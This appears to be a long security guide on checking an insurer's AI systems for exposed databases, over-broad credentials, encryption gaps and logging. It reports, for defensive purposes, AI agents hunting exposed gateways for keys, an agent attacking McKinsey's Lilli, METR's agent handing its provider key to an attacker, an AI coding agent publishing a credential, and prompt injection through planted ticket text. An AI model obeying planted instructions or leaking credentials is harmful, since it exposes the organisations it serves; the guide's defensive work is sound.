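UpGuard mostly examined table structures and field names. Over half of the databases had fields suggesting personal information, and a smaller share seemed to store passwords or login tokens. UpGuard looked at a few databases more closely to confirm the data were real. One held records of 65,467 users of a service for adult-content creators, including more than 100,000 private messages and details from identity documents. Another, linked to an African country's consular service, exposed personal data and addresses of 25,000 people.

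Antipov thinks the risk is greater when an AI coding agent builds the app, because the agent can create the tables and get the app working without restricting any role. An ordinary user would notice nothing wrong. Supabase now turns on row-level security by default for tables created through its control panel. Since May 30, 2026, it has also been phasing in a rule that tables in new projects are not automatically available through the data interface. But existing tables keep their old permissions, and scripts and agents can still create tables without row-level security.

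To test row-level security, the engineer needs at least two test customers with one ticket each, because an empty table would return no tickets even if the rules were missing. The engineer requests all tickets using only the public key, then repeats the request as each customer. The first request should return nothing, and each customer should see only their own ticket. Trying to edit one customer's ticket as the other is also worthwhile, because reading and writing can have separate rules.

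These tests don't cover Supabase's privileged service role. Willison notes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that this role bypasses all row-level security. A key for it must never appear in a website's code.

### McKinsey's Lilli

An open interface can be a serious weakness even when it returns nothing confidential by itself. On February 28, 2026, an AI agent built by the security company CodeWall attacked Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform for research and client work, without any credentials. According to Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), the agent found 22 API endpoints (addresses that accept requests from other programs) that required no authentication. It then exploited a SQL injection flaw, a coding error that lets an attacker insert database commands into a request.

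Within two hours, the agent could read and write the production database. It had access to 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 confidential files and 3.68 million passages used for document search. It could also have changed 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that control how Lilli answers. McKinsey fixed the problem quickly and reported no evidence that anyone other than the researchers had reached client data.

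Lilli had both missing logins and a coding error, though it is often grouped with simple misconfigurations. Requiring a login on all 22 endpoints would have stopped a stranger from using this route, but any employee could still have exploited the coding error. Fixing only the coding error would have left the endpoints open to strangers, who could have exploited the next flaw. In a simpler case that came to light in March, the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases of Sears chatbot transcripts and call recordings that had no password protection.

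### How soon attackers find an open service

Attackers now use AI agents to search for open gateways. In November 2026, Amazon reported on decoys it had run from October 3 to November 5, some posing as model APIs. The attackers' agents used those as if they were real models, sending them their instructions, tool histories and findings. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that searched for LiteLLM, Dify, Open WebUI and similar tools, extracted the model providers' keys stored in them, tested the keys and pooled those that worked. Such keys let the attackers run models at the owners' expense.

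The agents looked for many of the faults in the engineer's test, including management pages with no login, default administrator passwords and LiteLLM's example key. They also looked for unfinished installations that the first visitor could claim. They found their targets through internet scanning services, certificate logs, public code and Telegram channels.

Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that this evidence comes from decoys and includes few details about victims. The agents' records mention "hundreds of targets", but these were not necessarily compromised. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe attacks on real, exposed AI systems in which intruders exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous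 Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) covers the agent software behind the campaign that Amazon saw. Some intrusions using ARTEX went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

Large request counts can exaggerate the number of attackers. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* recorded 2,704 requests to decoy gateways. The requests came from many addresses, but one automated tool appeared to have sent them all. The request Zenity Labs published used the example key.

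Attackers find new services quickly. In December Amazon released figures on how soon a new decoy receives its first attack aimed at AI software. The median fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the fastest attack arrived in 87 seconds, according to a Chinese-language report by 林 (2026), *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*. Attackers may take longer to find real services than decoys, which are designed to be found. Even so, if the insurer's developer opens the tool server to the internet at noon for a quick demonstration, an outside test at midnight could easily be too late. The test should run whenever a public address appears or changes, and ideally before the component behind it holds any real data.

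## Checking what keys and service identities can do

A component that blocks requests without a credential will still respond to anyone with a valid one, so the insurer's engineer has to find out which credentials exist, where people and programs keep them, and what each one can read or change. This is harder than testing for a missing login, because an identity's permissions can come from several places at once.

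### Long-lived keys and short-lived tokens

A long-lived key is a string of characters that works until somebody cancels it. When a model provider receives the insurer's key, it checks that the key is genuine and bills the insurer. It normally doesn't check whether the request came from the insurer's gateway or a thief's laptop, so anyone who has the key can use it.

A program with a service identity can often do without a long-lived key. It requests a token from the cloud platform, which checks which machine or job made the request before issuing a token that soon expires. Glean's *Set up GCP cloud logging service credential* describes an AI agent that reads cloud logs this way, so customers never upload or manage a long-lived key. Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful, but most tokens work for any holder until then, and a thief who can keep running code on the machine can keep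 requesting new ones.

A platform can also restrict where a token works. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes tokens that work only from the environment running the agent and produce an error anywhere else. Customers can turn this protection off with one setting, which Google strongly discourages, so the engineer should check that setting. The protection doesn't stop an intruder who uses the token from inside the agent's environment.

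### Finding stored credentials

Keys turn up in source code, notebooks, configuration files, pipeline settings and support tickets. Scanners can find many of them because keys often have a recognisable format. The search has to include old versions of the code, because a key deleted from the current version stays in the repository's history. If the repository was ever public, the engineer should assume someone has copied the key.

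Orca Security found at least one AI key in an unsafe place at 40% of customers using Anthropic's software library, 28.4% of those using OpenAI's and 24.9% of those using Hugging Face's. These figures come from the same 2026 sample as its counts of AI services. In Orca's 2024 report, the shares were lower for Anthropic (13%) and OpenAI (20%) but higher for Hugging Face (35%). The figures count a customer with one forgotten key in a test script the same as a customer with 500 in production, and they don't show how many keys an outsider could have reached.

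Orca found OpenAI and Hugging Face keys in the code history of at most 2.5% of each service's users. Searching only repositories would probably miss most stored keys, although the figures may also be low because a tool that mainly scans cloud machines covers few repositories.

Key-based login was still enabled at 94.1% of Orca's customers that use Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Orca's summary says these deployments rely on keys, but the data doesn't establish that, because an enabled option may be unused. Key login is still a risk even when unused. Orca also found that 82.8% had a deployment that accepts connections from any internet address, so at least 76.9% had both settings, though not necessarily on the same deployment. If the logs show that no program uses a key, the engineer can turn off key login without breaking anything.

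### Working out what an identity may do

The engineer next lists each identity's direct, inherited and default permissions. Direct permissions are those somebody attached to the identity itself. Inherited permissions come from a group it belongs to, or from the project or organisation that contains it. On Google Cloud, for example, an administrator can grant a role (a named set of permissions) to every agent in an organisation with one command. An identity gets default permissions when somebody switches a service on. These are the easiest to overlook because nobody at the insurer chose them.

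Some rules take permissions away. An administrator may have forbidden certain actions, or confined an identity to one folder of resources, whatever its other permissions allow. A token can also have scopes, which limit the services it works with. A request succeeds only if both the token's scopes and the identity's permissions allow it.

Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, a post for the security company XM Cyber, describe extracting a token for a Google service identity whose role included permission to obtain tokens for other accounts. The token's scopes blocked those operations, so an engineer who read only the role would have overestimated the danger.

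Engineers probably underestimate an identity's permissions more often than they overestimate them. If an identity can start a job that runs as a second identity, it effectively has the second identity's permissions, even if its own list doesn't include them. The engineer has to follow these links from one identity to the next until there are no more.

### Comparing permissions with use

Access logs show which permissions an identity has used over a period such as the past 90 days. The rest are candidates for removal, and Tenable's *The hidden cost of AI speed* suggests there are many. It cites the company's 2026 cloud report, which classed 73% of roles for Amazon SageMaker, a service for building and training models, as inactive. The figure was 70% for roles belonging to agents on Amazon Bedrock, compared with 37% for all non-human identities.

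Abandoned experiments could easily explain the difference. But Tenable sells tools for finding excess permissions, and it gives no sample size alongside these figures. It also doesn't define "inactive", which could mean unused for a week or for a year. Tenable also reports that 52% of non-human identities have excessive permissions, and that 18% of organisations have given AI services administrative permissions that they rarely audit.

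An unused permission may still be necessary. A job that retrains a model every December will look idle in a 90-day log taken in October, so the engineer should ask the owner before removing anything. It is also sensible to withdraw permissions reversibly and then watch for refused requests. Revoking a key takes more preparation, because every program that uses it needs a new key first.

### How a notebook hands over its role

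A cloud notebook usually runs under a role. The cloud platform supplies temporary credentials for that role through the instance metadata service, a web address that works only from inside the machine. In version 1 of Amazon's service, any program on the machine can request the credentials without authenticating.

An intruder who gets code running in the notebook, perhaps through a malicious package, can therefore request the credentials and copy them elsewhere. The stolen credentials carry the role's full permissions until they expire. On a web server, the intruder may not need to run code. If a flaw makes the server fetch any address a visitor supplies, the intruder can supply the metadata address and read the reply. Orca notes that the metadata service's lack of authentication enabled the theft of credentials in the 2019 breach of Capital One, an American bank.

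Version 2 requires a program to obtain a session token with one type of request and then include it in the next. An outsider exploiting a flaw that only lets them choose an address usually can't complete both steps. Code running on the machine can, so version 2 protects a notebook, which is designed to run code, less than it protects a web server. The engineer also has to check that the machine refuses version 1, since Amazon lets customers leave both versions on.

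Among Orca's SageMaker customers, 47.9% had not configured version 2 of the instance metadata service (IMDSv2), down from 77% in 2024. It is more worrying that 6.3% had a notebook with administrative permissions, because an intruder in that notebook could take over the whole cloud account.

### Default permissions on Vertex AI

Agents deployed on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems, could run under a "service agent", an identity that Google creates and manages. Palo Alto Networks' *Double Agents* examined what that identity could do by default. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that queried Google's metadata service. When they called the agent, it returned the service agent's credentials.

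Those credentials let them list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. If the insurer kept its letters and payroll files in the same project, a support agent's identity could have read both. The credentials also gave access to private Google repositories containing the platform's code. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) dates the disclosure to March 31, 2026.

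The researchers planted the malicious tool in their own agent, so the experiment doesn't show how an outsider would get in. Shparaga and Hasson had described one route in January. Someone with permission to update an agent could add code to one of its tools and gain the service agent's permissions, including permission to read all chat sessions. They also found that a user with a read-only role could open an administrator's command line on a Ray cluster in Vertex AI. Google told them the services were "working as intended".

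After Palo Alto Networks' disclosure, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses these accounts. It also advised customers to replace the default identity with their own service account that has only the permissions the agent needs. Palo Alto Networks doesn't report that Google reduced the default permissions. Most customers wouldn't want a chatbot to be able to read every bucket, so for them the default is still a misconfiguration.

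Google Cloud now also offers a separate identity for each agent. By default, this identity lets the agent use models and access its own logs, sessions and memories, but little else. Google Cloud says other accounts cannot impersonate it and developers cannot create long-lived keys for it. Customers have to select it when they create the agent. To check an existing agent, the engineer can read its "effective identity" field, which shows a service agent or service account if the agent isn't using its own separate identity.

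### The insurer's notebook role

The insurer's inventory lists "a cloud credential" for the fine-tuning notebook. Suppose the engineer finds that the notebook has two. One is its role, and the other is a long-lived key to the data scientist's own account, which someone pasted into the first cell two years ago. That account can read every bucket, so restricting the role's permissions would achieve very little while the key still works. The notebook doesn't need the key, so the insurer can revoke it.

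The role's permissions might look like this.

| Permission before | Where it came from | Use in 90 days | Permission after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 31 buckets | Default | One folder of 500 sample letters | Read that folder |
| Write to all 31 buckets | Direct, added to fix an error | One folder for trained models | Write to that folder |
| Run or enable any AI model | Inherited from the data science group | One model | Run that model |
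| Start jobs as the build pipeline | Inherited from the same group | None | None |
| Write logs | Default | Daily | Write logs |

Before the permissions were trimmed, an intruder in the notebook could read or alter all 40,000 letters and run expensive models. The fourth permission was probably the most dangerous, because the build pipeline can release a new version of the assistant to customers. After trimming, a breach would be much smaller but still serious, because the intruder could read 500 letters and tamper with the fine-tuned model.

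The engineer should confirm the result from inside the notebook. Reading a letter outside the sample folder should fail, and an ordinary training run should succeed. Editing the role's own list would leave the two inherited permissions in place, so to remove them the engineer has to take the role out of the group or add a rule that forbids them.

### Tool servers that act under their own identity

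The insurer's tool server has one token for the ticket system, and the token can read and update every ticket. Closing the server to strangers leaves a different problem:

1. A customer logs in and asks the assistant about ticket 5512, which belongs to someone else.
2. The model requests ticket 5512 from the tool server.
3. The tool server passes the request to the ticket system with its own token.
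4. The ticket system confirms that the tool server may read ticket 5512 and returns it.

Every login worked, but no component checked whether the customer was entitled to the ticket. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The Vertex AI attacks that Shparaga and Hasson found are also confused deputy attacks.

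*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) says that MCP tools often have more authority than they need. The extra authority makes prompt injection more damaging, because an agent that obeys instructions planted in a ticket can use whatever access it has to other systems.

Their remedy is to authenticate each user and give the server only that user's permissions. The ticket system itself can then refuse access to ticket 5512. If it can't, the tool server can filter tickets by customer number. The tool server must get that number from the customer's login session, because the model might supply whatever number a customer typed.

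Some agents need their own identity, such as an agent that summarises all of the day's tickets for a manager. That agent probably doesn't need permission to update them.

The engineer can reuse the two test customers from the row-level security check. It is best to send the request straight to the tool server, because a refusal from the chatbot might only mean that the model declined this time.

### Gateways that hold many keys

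An AI gateway makes some permissions easier to manage. Each application gets its own gateway key, which the insurer can limit or cancel separately, and the model providers' keys stay in one place. But anyone who takes over the gateway gets all the providers' keys.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what an intruder could take from a LiteLLM gateway, including every configured provider key, the database login, tokens for any connected tools, and the prompts and answers passing through. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys it stores in its database, but the secret that decrypts them is on the same machine. The intruder can therefore decrypt the keys and use them from elsewhere, where the gateway's spending limits and logs no longer apply. The insurer should also set limits with the providers, wherever they allow it.

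An intruder can also change a model's replies. In Obsidian's demonstration, a compromised gateway replaced a reply with a forged command, and a coding agent ran it on the developer's computer.

Obsidian got in through software flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator. LiteLLM had fully fixed them by version 1.83.14 in April 2026. An administrator key copied from the setup guide would have given an attacker the same access without any flaw. In one of the flaws, a setting meant to restrict a key to certain functions could also give it functions that its owner's role didn't allow. Restricted keys are therefore worth testing with a request that should be denied.

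Outside suppliers can concentrate keys in the same way. Secure Blink reports that Braintrust, which helps customers evaluate AI systems, confirmed in May 2026 that someone had broken into one of its Amazon cloud accounts. The account contained the keys that customers had given Braintrust for calling AI models, and Braintrust asked all of them to replace those keys. Even a customer that stored its own keys perfectly would have been affected, so the insurer's inventory should record which suppliers hold copies of its keys.

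### The tokens stolen from Drift

Drift is an AI chat tool for sales teams, owned by the software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to other systems, such as the customer database Salesforce, by granting it OAuth tokens. OAuth is a standard that lets one service act in another without the user's password. It often pairs a short-lived access token with a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens. A stolen refresh token is therefore nearly as useful to a thief as a long-lived key.

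According to The Record, an intruder had access to a Salesloft account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025. The intruder later got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and stole customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder reached the tokens or why they were stored there.

According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thief used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. The thief then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that would open other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20. On August 28, Google's investigators confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration.

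The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News counted 22 that had confirmed an impact by September. The true number of victims is probably between the two, since some companies never announce a breach.

Even if the customers made no mistake with their own logins, they could have reduced the damage by limiting what Drift's identity could read and by keeping passwords out of support cases. Limits did help with email, where the thief could only have reached Google Workspace accounts specifically connected to Drift. Larsen and colleagues say the thief accessed a very small number of these accounts.

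### LLMjacking

A thief can also make money from an AI credential that gives no access to private data. LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. CyberTalk's *LLM cyber threats loom large* described the first reported case in May 2024, in which attackers used stolen cloud credentials, intending to sell model access to other criminals. Orca says daily charges for a single victim reached $46,000 in the cases documented around that time.

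Selling access to models through stolen accounts has since become a business. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes sellers who route customers' requests through an intermediate server that draws on many stolen accounts and hides the credentials. Some attackers also try to enable models the victim never turned on. A credential that can only run one model is therefore safer than one that can also enable others, as the notebook's role could before its permissions were trimmed.

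Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, its incident-response business. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some of these cases exceeded $100,000 in a day. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that some victims' total losses reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Companies tend to call in Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, so typical losses are probably lower. David also describes Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited AI use for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys.

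Small companies can suffer too. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent $180 a month. In February 2026, someone used their Google key to run up about $82,000 in charges in two days. The account comes from one developer's Reddit post.

The most detailed account comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2026 one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud machine that was supposed to require a Google login. A flaw in the AI-written application silently disabled the login, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the machine and asked an agent for the key it used to access its model provider, and the agent gave it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the provider had given METR for free.

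That is nearly $29,000 a day, but METR was used to heavy usage and odd error messages from its own experiments. It paid nothing for the credits, so there was no bill to alert it, and that type of key could not be given a spending limit at the time. The key only worked for publicly available models, and METR found no sign that the attacker had reached anything sensitive. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and started monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

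## Checking encryption

The settings page for the letters' bucket shows that encryption is on, but this is true of almost any bucket at a large cloud company, so the insurer's engineer learns very little from it. The engineer also needs to know who can get the letters decrypted and where their text exists in readable form after it leaves the bucket.

### How envelope encryption works

Cloud storage normally uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the file and a second key encrypts the first. When the insurer stores a letter, the steps are roughly these:

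1. The key service creates a new data key and gives the storage service two copies of it, one readable and one encrypted with a master key.
2. The storage service encrypts the letter with the readable copy, then discards that copy.
3. It saves the encrypted letter and the encrypted data key together.

To read the letter, the storage service sends the encrypted data key back to the key service, which decrypts it with the master key. The storage service then decrypts the letter with the data key and sends it to the caller. The master key never leaves the key service, so a thief who copies the disk can't decrypt the data key or the letter.

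In the strictest arrangement, the caller needs permission both to read the file and to use the master key. Amazon's S3 storage works this way when the customer manages the key. On Google Cloud Storage and Azure Storage, the customer usually lets the storage service use the key, and the service then decrypts the file for anyone with permission to read it. All three providers call their arrangement customer-managed encryption, but only Amazon's would stop a thief who has permission to read the file but not to use the key.

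### Who controls the master key

The cloud company creates a provider-managed master key and decides when to replace it, and the customer cannot switch it off. A customer-managed key gives the customer that control, although the cloud company usually still stores the key.

| Threat | No encryption | Provider-managed key | Customer-managed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen disk | Thief reads the files | Thief cannot read the files | Same as provider-managed |
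| Public bucket | Anyone reads the files | Anyone reads the files | Strangers fail if callers need permission to use the key |
| Stolen credential with read rights | Thief reads the files | Thief reads the files | Thief fails only if the credential lacks permission to use the key |
| Insider at the provider | Needs access to the storage | Needs access to the storage and the key system | Same, but the customer can disable the key and may see its use in a log |
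| Need to cut off access at once | Change permissions on every copy | Same | Disable one key |

A customer-managed key adds no protection against many thefts. The job that indexes the insurer's letters has to read them, so its service identity has permission to use both the bucket and the key. Anyone who steals that identity's credential gets both permissions. The key would stop a thief who stole the credential of, for example, a cost-reporting program that somebody had carelessly allowed to read every bucket.

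Disabling the key is the fastest way to block access to the data in the bucket, and it also makes backups under the same key unreadable. It doesn't affect copies elsewhere. The vector database has its own disk, probably encrypted under a different key, and would still return passages from the letters. A running machine may also hold an unencrypted data key in memory and keep working until someone restarts it.

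Customer-managed keys also create a risk of data loss. If an administrator permanently deletes the key, the insurer loses every letter that depends on it. For this reason, cloud companies usually enforce a waiting period before deletion.

The engineer can test the encryption with an identity that has permission to read the bucket but not to use the key. Downloading a letter should fail. If it succeeds, either the storage service decrypts files for every authorised reader, or the letter is encrypted with a different key. The second explanation is common, because changing a bucket's default key normally affects only new files. The engineer should therefore try both an old letter and a recent one, then list who can use the key and who can change that list. An administrator with full permissions in the account can often do both, even if nobody intended it.

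### Is AI encryption "effectively absent"?

In its 2026 report, Orca Security describes encryption as "effectively absent" across all clouds because 87% to 98% of organisations using AI services have not configured customer-managed keys. According to Orca's summary, these organisations rely on the provider's default encryption, which protects against a stolen disk as well as customer-managed keys do. The percentages therefore don't measure how much data is unencrypted.

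The range also leaves out one of Orca's own results.

| Service | Cloud | Organisations without a customer-managed key |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker notebooks | Amazon | 98.4% |
| Vertex AI models | Google | 94.8% |
| Azure OpenAI accounts | Microsoft | 91.6% |
| Bedrock custom models | Amazon | 89.5% |
| Bedrock training-data buckets | Amazon | 89.5% |
| Vertex AI training pipelines | Google | 87.5% |
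| SageMaker endpoint configurations | Amazon | 8.3% |

An endpoint configuration controls how SageMaker runs a finished model for other programs to use. More than nine in ten organisations had a customer-managed key in this configuration. The four Amazon figures average 71.4%, which Orca prints in a separate table and which is well below its headline range. Even this average means little, because it weights every service equally and counts the same Bedrock organisations twice.

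Orca suggests that companies take more care over models serving real users than over training and experiments. If so, the gap matters because notebooks and training buckets often hold the least processed data. The insurer's notebook, for example, contains sample letters that include diagnoses.

Orca's report also lists "No KMS encryption at rest" for 78.3% of SageMaker customers. KMS is Amazon's key management service, so this probably also means that the customer has not chosen a key, rather than that the disk is unencrypted. The 78.3% figure is lower than the 98.4% for notebooks, perhaps because about a fifth of SageMaker customers have no notebooks.

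There is still a decent case for customer-managed keys. Orca points out that without them a company cannot revoke access without the provider or set its own schedule for replacing keys, and can see little of how the keys are used. With customer-managed keys, the insurer could give bucket permissions to one team and key permissions to another, so that a mistake by either team alone would not expose the letters. It could also show a hospital that it had withdrawn access to the hospital's records on a particular day.

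Orca's argument about stolen credentials is weaker. Orca says that companies with exposed AI keys have no second line of defence for their training data and models, but the exposed keys it counted were for OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and an OpenAI key doesn't give access to a bucket on Amazon. A customer-managed key for the letters' bucket is worth having, but I expect the insurer would gain much more from putting a password on its vector database.

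### Encryption in transit ends at every intermediary

Encryption in transit protects one connection at a time. When a customer asks about a claim, the text travels from the browser to the assistant, then to the AI gateway, then to a model provider. The assistant and the gateway each decrypt the text and encrypt it again for the next connection. Anyone who controls the gateway can therefore read all of the text, even though an eavesdropper on the network sees nothing useful.

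The engineer should test each connection separately. An unencrypted request should fail, including one from inside the network, where people often leave encryption off. The programs should also refuse to connect to a server whose certificate is invalid. Developers sometimes disable that check to get a test working and forget to restore it, which lets an attacker pose as the gateway.

Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer many models through one API. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that these services pass each request to an inference provider, a company that runs the model. That provider may pass the request on again. A customer with a single contract and a perfectly encrypted connection can therefore be sending its prompts to several companies it doesn't know.

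### Two million prompts with planted keys

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test of what happens to prompts along these chains. Dragos, a security company that mostly protects industrial systems, planted canary tokens in two million prompts and found three breached providers. A canary token is a fake secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it shows that somebody has read the text around it.

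KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how researchers sent prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained its own web links and credentials, including working Amazon keys for empty accounts with full logging. When someone tried a key, Dragos could identify the prompt it came from, along with the model, the route and the privacy setting. The researchers also traced about two thousand routes, several hundred of which included a system they couldn't identify.

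In the largest theft, an attacker took a couple of hundred keys from one provider in late October. Dragos had sent each key in only one request, and the attacker stole every request sent during a few short periods. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. This is unconfirmed, but if it is right, no prompt-retention setting could have protected the keys.

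Some of the requests stolen from the other two providers carried a "zero data retention" flag, which is supposed to mean the provider doesn't routinely store the prompt. The thieves tested some keys within hours. They listed storage buckets, searched for more secrets and tried to switch on AI models, much as in the LLMjacking cases.

Dragos also found leaks that needed no break-in. On a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers turned on logging and collected the prompts. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in as administrator of a test server Dragos had set up.

 

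A Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. For requests marked as zero retention or no data collection, the share was about two-thirds, so the flags evidently made no difference. In one case, someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. KBY Technologies reports this as proof of a stored copy of the full prompt, but a stored list of links would explain it just as well.

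According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the lab MiniMax has described such a system. MiniMax said its security monitoring extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them and automatically visited some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. It has switched the system off on the routes it identified, and found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the visits to the links.

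林 (2026), in *測試逾 200 萬個提示詞 資安業者揭 3 家 AI 推理商遭駭洩漏金鑰*, reports Dragos's own warning that a used canary token shows that data left its intended path, but not why. The method cannot distinguish a provider whose logs an intruder is copying from one that sells its logs. It also misses anyone who reads prompts without using the tokens in them, so three is the minimum number of breached providers.

Other companies' actions support the main findings. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced on November 22 that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter has not named the providers, and they may not be the three that Dragos found.

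Together AI is one of the providers on OpenRouter's list of security announcements. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company's AI coding agent published a credential on GitHub. The credential gave access to a private store of customers' prompts, and an intruder downloaded samples that included five planted credentials. Encrypting the store would not have protected the prompts, because the published credential had permission to read them.

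The insurer can reduce its exposure by buying directly from the companies that run the models. If it uses OpenRouter, it can restrict requests to zero-retention endpoints and exclude providers that may store data, since OpenRouter allows these providers by default. Turning off training in the account settings is not enough, because it still allows providers that keep prompts without training on them. The insurer can also plant its own canary token in a test ticket.

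### What confidential computing adds

Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that a provider processes prompts in readable form. Confidential computing is meant to close this remaining gap by running the model in a protected environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code running inside. The customer's program can check the attestation and then encrypt the prompt so that only that environment can decrypt it. Miller (2026) notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that a gateway can then pass the prompt along without being able to read it.

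The protection depends on configuration. Miller reports that the breached server at Phala, a provider that sells only this kind of service, was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, NEAR AI, an attacker exploited a flaw in the model-serving software inside the protected environment. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker could have observed confidential requests on that server. According to Miller, the vulnerable function was meant to require an administrator password, but NEAR AI had never set one.

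Confidential computing also has weaknesses. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that requires control of the server and a device attached to its memory, which a dishonest operator could arrange but a remote thief could not. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research in which an attacker redirected a connection to a compromised machine after the customer had checked a genuine one. Confidential computing is a useful extra layer for the insurer if the insurer's programs check the attestation and send nothing when the check fails.

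### Embeddings are not encryption

Creating an embedding involves no secret key, even though the result looks scrambled, and the numbers have to preserve the text's meaning for the search to work. Someone who steals an embedding can guess a sentence, embed the guess with the same model and see how close the two embeddings are. For example, a thief could test a suspicion that a particular customer has cancer.

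Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) automated the guessing in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Their program proposed a text, then repeatedly embedded it, compared the result with the target embedding and corrected the text. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly two dozen words each) exactly, and 89% of full names in a set of clinical notes. Longer passages were much harder to recover. With OpenAI's ada-002 embedding model, the program recovered only about 8% of 128-token passages word for word, though it got many of the others partly right.

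That attack needed a program trained for each embedding model and many queries to the model. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov later recovered key information without training a separate program for each model (*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, 2025). Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, using only the stolen embeddings (*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, 2025). For some pairs of models, they could then extract information about as many as 80% of the emails they tested.

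Old embeddings also stay in use for a long time because replacing them means processing every document again. Orca found ada-002 at 29.1% of organisations using AI cloud services, more than two years after OpenAI released better and cheaper replacements. Orca's description of a leaked vector database as "effectively a leaked document store" is accurate for the insurer, whose database keeps the passages next to the embeddings. It is too strong for embeddings of long passages stored alone, from which a thief would probably get names and the gist but not the full text.

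Deleting those passages would therefore reduce the damage from a leak, but the database would still not be safe to publish. Encrypting its disk would not protect it from strangers on the network either, because the database normally decrypts the embeddings to search them and would return results to anyone whose connection it accepts.

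## Checking what is logged and who can read it

A thief who searches the insurer's vector database with a stolen credential will probably leave no trace unless somebody has turned on search logging. But if the log includes customers' questions and passages from their letters, a thief may be able to take these from the log instead of the database. The engineer therefore has to check whether the logs record too little to reconstruct a theft and whether they contain data worth stealing. A company can have both problems, for example if it keeps every chat for years but never records who reads them.

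### Three kinds of record and their defaults

Records of setting changes show who made a bucket public or gave an identity a new role. Access records show which identity read a file, searched a database or called a model, and when, but usually not the content. Prompt logs contain the text of questions and answers, and often the passages sent with the questions.

On the three largest clouds, the default settings for AI services reliably cover only some of this.

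| Record | Amazon Bedrock | Google Agent Platform | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting changes | On | Always on | Partly on |
| Model calls, without the text | On at one address, off at another | Off | Not saved |
| Prompts and answers | Off | Off | Needs a separate gateway |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, records most model calls on Bedrock automatically. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, each entry shows who made the call, when, and from which internet address. AWS records calls to agents and searches of a knowledge base (a store of company documents) only if the customer turns this on and pays extra. Recording prompts and answers requires a separate setting, which AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes as off by default. The setting applies to one geographic region at a time.

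Bedrock also has two addresses that programs can call, and their logging differs. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* lists model calls to one of them, bedrock-mantle, among the records that are off by default. The prompt log doesn't cover that address. A developer who moved the assistant from the other address to bedrock-mantle could therefore lose both records without changing a logging setting. Alerts that look for events from the old address would also stop triggering.

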